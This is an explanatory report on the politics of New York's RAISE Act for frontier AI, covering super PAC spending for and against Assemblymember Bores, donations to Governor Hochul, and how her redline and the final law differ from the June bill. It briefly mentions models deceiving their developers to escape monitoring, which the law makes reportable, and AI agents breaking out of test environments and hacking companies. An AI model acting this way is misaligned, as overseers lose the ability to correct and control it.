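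The San Francisco Public Press also reported that the super PAC Leading the Future itself donated to Hochul's campaign, but this is probably a mistake. The article gives no amount or date, and LittleSis, which reviewed every donor of $5,000 or more, does not mention such a gift. The same passage credits Leading the Future with a campaign to "champion responsible AI", a phrase that Transformer found in AIN's contract with J Strategies. The Public Press seems to have confused Leading the Future with AIN, and may also have confused it with Conway, one of the super PAC's backers. The State Board of Elections' records would show whether Leading the Future donated.

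### The super PAC and Bores's race for Congress

Leading the Future launched in August 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported on August 26. The San Francisco Public Press places its creation after the fight over California's law, which ended in late September, but Fortune's report is better evidence because it was published at the time. News coverage described the group as a $100 million effort from the start. By the end of the year it had raised $50.8 million, including $12.5 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026).

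It and its affiliates still had $49.6 million of that in the bank, so unless they had unpaid bills or other income, they had spent only about $1.2 million nationwide in 2025. They spent at most a small fraction of the $100 million on the RAISE Act before Hochul signed it.

In November the super PAC's leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, said they would try to sink Bores's campaign for Congress. TechCrunch called this a "multibillion-dollar effort", which turned out to be far off. Think Big, an affiliate of Leading the Future, released the first attack ad in the week of December 8, as Hochul was sending back her redline. The ad criticised Bores for writing a bill that would "crush innovation" and cost New York jobs. The primary was more than six months away, and Lapowsky suggested the ad may have been meant partly for Hochul.

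Most of the money came in 2026. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, counted $19 million from groups supporting Bores and $8 million from Leading the Future against him. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported $6 million in spending against him through Think Big alone. Micah Lasher won the June 23 primary with 39% of the vote, helped by a $10 million contribution from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Lasher promised to pursue much the same AI regulation as Bores.

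The "proxy war" headline makes it sound as though OpenAI and Anthropic paid for all this themselves. Anthropic did back Public First, the main network supporting Bores, but Rogelberg does not say how much of the $19 million came from the company. Mission Local's review of federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026 lists no gift from OpenAI itself on either side. The filings do show large sums from people who work at the two companies:

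| Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---:|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | Public First | $1 million |
| Five other Anthropic employees | Public First | $2.2 million |
| Daniel Ziegler, Anthropic employee | Dream NYC, a pro-Bores super PAC | $790,000 |
| 45 Anthropic employees | Bores's own campaign | $254,000 |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna | Leading the Future and MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump super PAC | $50 million |
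| Two OpenAI employees | Guardrails Alliance, a pro-regulation committee | $205,000 |
| One OpenAI employee | Dream NYC | $200,000 |
| 16 OpenAI employees | Bores's own campaign | $86,000 |

The sum of these amounts is not the cost of the race, because Public First and Leading the Future also spent money elsewhere. OpenAI's president funded the campaign against Bores, while some of its employees gave money to support him. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that their employees donate as private individuals. Federal law limits each person to $7,000 per candidate across a primary and general election, so the $254,000 Bores received from Anthropic employees must have come from dozens of people. He had received $186,000 from them by the end of March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*.

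Adam Kovacevich, who founded Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that super PACs spend partly to send a signal to other politicians. He said Leading the Future wanted to show them that it would target anyone who pushed for AI regulation without the industry's input, while Public First wanted to show that it would support those who did.

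## Did the money change the law that was signed?

Money may have helped weaken the RAISE Act, but no public evidence shows that it did. In December 2025 Governor Hochul proposed replacing the entire bill with California's SB 53, a change that parts of the industry had asked for. Her stated reason, that New York should match California, fits her proposal better than rival explanations. But technology lobbyists were making the same argument, so they may still have influenced her.

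### From the redline to the final law

The bill reached Hochul on Tuesday, December 9, and she sent back her redline the same day, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*. The redline replaced everything the Legislature had passed with SB 53, almost word for word. She reportedly threatened to veto the bill without these changes, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Legislative leaders would not accept a straight copy of SB 53. Sources close to the talks expected a veto if Hochul held firm, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations*, an article by the Albany news outlet City & State.

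On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Hochul and the sponsors reached a compromise the following week, and she signed the June version of the RAISE Act on December 19, eight days after Trump's order, as the law firm Alston & Bird noted.

The agreed changes took three more months to become law. Legislators introduced the Assembly version on January 6, 2026, and Gounardes introduced the Senate version, S8828, two days later. S8828 cleared the Assembly on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. The original act was to take effect on March 19, 90 days after she signed it, so on a literal reading the June text, including its release ban, was in force for eight days before she signed the changes.

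The amendment moved the start date to January 1, 2027. Developers could begin registering with the state in November 2026, and that month Attorney General Letitia James set up a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

### The three texts compared

The table's June column follows the bill text from the New York State Senate, and the last column follows S8828 (New York State Senate, 2026). The redline column is less certain because it relies on what Lapowsky, Dayen and City & State reported about a document that the governor's office did not discuss publicly.

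| | June bill | Hochul's redline | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has the main duties** | Developers that trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such models | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Same as the redline |
| **Releasing unsafe models** | Banned if the release would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban | No ban |
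| **Reportable incident** | Critical harm, or an event such as theft of a model that gives evidence of increased risk | Harm that has already happened | Death, injury or catastrophic harm from specified causes, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially greater risk |
| **Reporting deadline** | 72 hours | 15 days, or sooner if there is an imminent risk of death | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
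| **Maximum penalty** | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million for any violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| **New state office** | None; reports go to the attorney general and the homeland security division | None reported | An office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules |

The sponsors' clearest win was the 72-hour deadline. The clock also starts once a developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, while the redline required a report only after a definite incident. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs*, the sponsors also strengthened the safety plans, which must describe "in detail" how a developer handles risks, while the redline had asked how it approaches them. The new office can add reporting requirements, and the largest developers must register with it and pay its costs.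 Gounardes called the result "the strongest law in the country".

That is debatable even compared with California's law, SB 53. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out that the RAISE Act lacks SB 53's protections for employees who report dangers. The sponsors had dropped their own whistleblower section before the June vote, so the redline did not cause that gap.

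The 72-hour deadline is also weaker than it sounds, because the definition of an incident changed. Under the June bill, a developer had to report the theft of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, within 72 hours if the theft gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the final law, theft counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Gounardes's office told the San Francisco Public Press that he had written the original wording to close this loophole in California's law. The Public Press and Lapowsky both describe the new reporting duty as applying almost entirely after harm. They are mostly right, although a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can trigger a report before anyone is hurt.

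The largest loss from the June bill was its release ban. The final law instead requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. If a company's framework says it will not release a model above some level of risk, the attorney general can fine it for doing so, but the company chooses that level. The June bill also let the attorney general seek a court order against violations, while the final law's section on violations mentions only fines.

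Those fines are a tenth of what they were. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the maximum for a first violation fell from 2% of annual revenue to 0.2%. Developers with less revenue must still report incidents and publish basic information about their models, but the attorney general's penalties apply only to large developers. The final law also drops the June bill's coverage of smaller models trained on a frontier model's outputs. Supporters had wanted that coverage partly to reach Chinese developers such as DeepSeek.

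A few changes made the bill stricter. The final law sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, down from 100. Large developers must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Dayen reported that the three-month schedule was already in Hochul's redline, so her edits added an obligation as well as removing others.

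### Did the super PAC scare Hochul?

One person who had read the redline told Lapowsky, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her [Hochul]." Leading the Future released its first ad against Bores the same week as the redline, and City & State observed that unhappy technology billionaires could also turn on Hochul when she sought re-election.

This is plausible, but an anonymous source's gut reaction is weak evidence. The ad probably came too late to prompt a redline sent the same week, so the group's November threat against Bores is a more likely cause. Journalists covering the talks reported no threat by the group against Hochul, and the group's announced targets were candidates for Congress.

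Hochul's later conduct also counts somewhat against the theory. In September 2026, less than two months before her election, she appeared with Bores and Gounardes to promote the RAISE Act. She said the state might consider requiring a "kill switch" to turn off a model in an emergency. Edwards (2026), in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*, called this a "significant about-face". By then Leading the Future had spent millions against Bores, so Hochul knew how much it could spend against an opponent.

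But the politics had changed since December. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, noted that AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies, and that executives of several AI companies had called for a slowdown. Being tough on AI may simply have become safer for a governor.

### Did donations decide it?

Dayen and the San Francisco Public Press both suggest that the industry's money got results. Dayen wrote that Hochul had adopted language favoured by interests that had recently held fundraisers for her. In a statement on the signing, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), the sponsors said that technology lobbyists and venture capitalists "spent millions" trying to kill or weaken the bill, but gave no breakdown. The documented spending is much smaller, at about $370,000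 for AIN's campaign and $93,500 in identified industry donations to Hochul.

The best evidence that the money changed the law is that nearly all the changes moved the bill towards what the industry wanted. The donations fit that explanation less well. Safety-linked donors gave Hochul about twice as much as LittleSis could trace to the technology industry, so if Hochul had followed the larger known sum, she would have signed the June bill unchanged. The industry total could be higher, since the fundraisers that Tech:NYC and Ron Conway held have no public totals.

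According to Lapowsky's sources, Hochul's redline also went further than Tech:NYC had asked, removing even the RAISE Act wording that the group preferred to SB 53's. Repaying Tech:NYC for a fundraiser would not have required this. The sources disliked the redline, though, and Tech:NYC declined to comment. When Hochul signed the act, Tech:NYC (2025) thanked her and called the alignment with California's law "a positive step". Conway, who hosted another fundraiser, had opposed the bill outright, so the redline may not have gone far enough for him.

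Hochul's spokesperson denied that donations affect her decisions, but any governor's office would say this, so the denial is weak evidence either way.

Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that he "felt a lot of pressure from the VC community" while negotiating the amendment. He mentioned online ads, text messages and the attack on Bores, and said that Andreessen Horowitz and industry groups had used a "tag-team approach". He also said that Hochul's office insisted on California's approach and that "we could not get them to see our point of view on that". His account is good evidence that the negotiators noticed the campaign, but weaker evidence about what moved Hochul. As the sponsor, he also had some reason to stress the other side's strength, because he had just given up his bill's main provisions.

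Dayen's anonymous sources thought Hochul had held on to the bill to collect money from both sides. She did use nearly all the time available, according to the IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. But within the same two weeks she signed three other AI bills and vetoed a health-data privacy bill, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Governor Signs Four AI-Related Bills; Vetoes Health Data Privacy Bill*. The theory could explain the delay but not why she chose California's text.

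### California and the federal government

Hochul gave two reasons of her own. In her signing memo, she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported. In her press release, she said the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*.

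The text supports the second reason. The San Francisco Public Press estimates that the provisions taken from SB 53 are about 95% identical to California's wording. Wanting to match California would also explain why the redline went beyond Tech:NYC's requests. If Hochul's staff copied a whole statute, they would have discarded the RAISE Act's wording without checking which parts the industry could accept.

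The complaint about specificity explains less. It could justify dropping the release ban, which depended on the meaning of "unreasonable", but not reducing the fine from $10 million to $1 million, since both amounts are equally specific. Hochul also didn't have to remove everything missing from California's SB 53 to match it. The final law keeps most of SB 53's language and adds a faster deadline and a new office.

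SB 53 was also partly a product of lobbying. The Public Press reported that in the weeks before it passed, California legislators cut its fines, loosened its reporting rules and removed outside audits after technology lobbyists objected. Anthropic alone spent $200,000 lobbying on SB 53, which it eventually endorsed. So Hochul could have sincerely wanted a uniform standard and still have adopted concessions that the industry won in Sacramento, with spending that would not appear in New York's records.

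Federal pressure probably mattered less. Bores said after the signing that the sponsors had defeated an attempt by Trump and his donors to stop the bill through executive action. Trump's order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and some had proposed SB 53 as a model for a national standard, so copying it may have looked safer. Hochul's redline came two days before the order, although Trump had already said he would sign one.

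Hochul's next decision is harder to square with the explanation that she was trying to avoid a fight with Washington. Within ten days of the order, she agreed to make the bill stronger than her redline, giving up some of the protection the redline offered against such a fight. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), described the result as "another unique state standard", in tension with Trump's push for a single national law.

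### Why the order of events doesn't settle it

Each of these explanations involves something that happened before or around the time of the redline. Lobbyists, donors and advertisers knew that Hochul would probably decide by the end of the year, so they had good reason to concentrate their efforts in the autumn. Their spending would have peaked just before her decision even if she had ignored all of it. California enacted SB 53 in late September, so the main explanation that doesn't involve New York money falls in the same few months as the fundraisers and ads. Hochul's private view of the bill in June is also unknown. If she already disliked the release ban then, the industry may have paid for a result it would have got anyway.

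Hochul's other decisions on technology help only a little in answering this question. In November 2026 she vetoed a bill requiring AI companies to warn users about inaccurate answers, which the Legislature had passed almost unanimously. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) reports that trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and others had lobbied against the bill and warned that it might be unconstitutional, and that Hochul gave much the same reason for her veto. The lobbyists may have had a good legal argument, even though the episode resembles the RAISE Act fight. In July 2026 she had ordered a year-long moratorium on building large data centres, which is hard to see as a favour to the AI industry.

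The effect of the supporters' donations is also hard to judge. Bores held a fundraiser for Hochul, and the bill still came out much weaker than the one he had passed. The money may still have made a difference, since without it Hochul might have vetoed the bill or replaced it with a plain copy of SB 53. The donations could have helped the sponsors be heard in the last week of talks, when they won back the 72-hour deadline.

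The Legislature's refusal to accept the redline could also explain those gains without donors' help. The largest developers already had to follow SB 53 in California, and one of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between a veto and signing a copy of that law. The sponsors therefore had little to lose by holding out, while Hochul would have had to explain vetoing a popular AI safety bill just as Trump was trying to block such laws.
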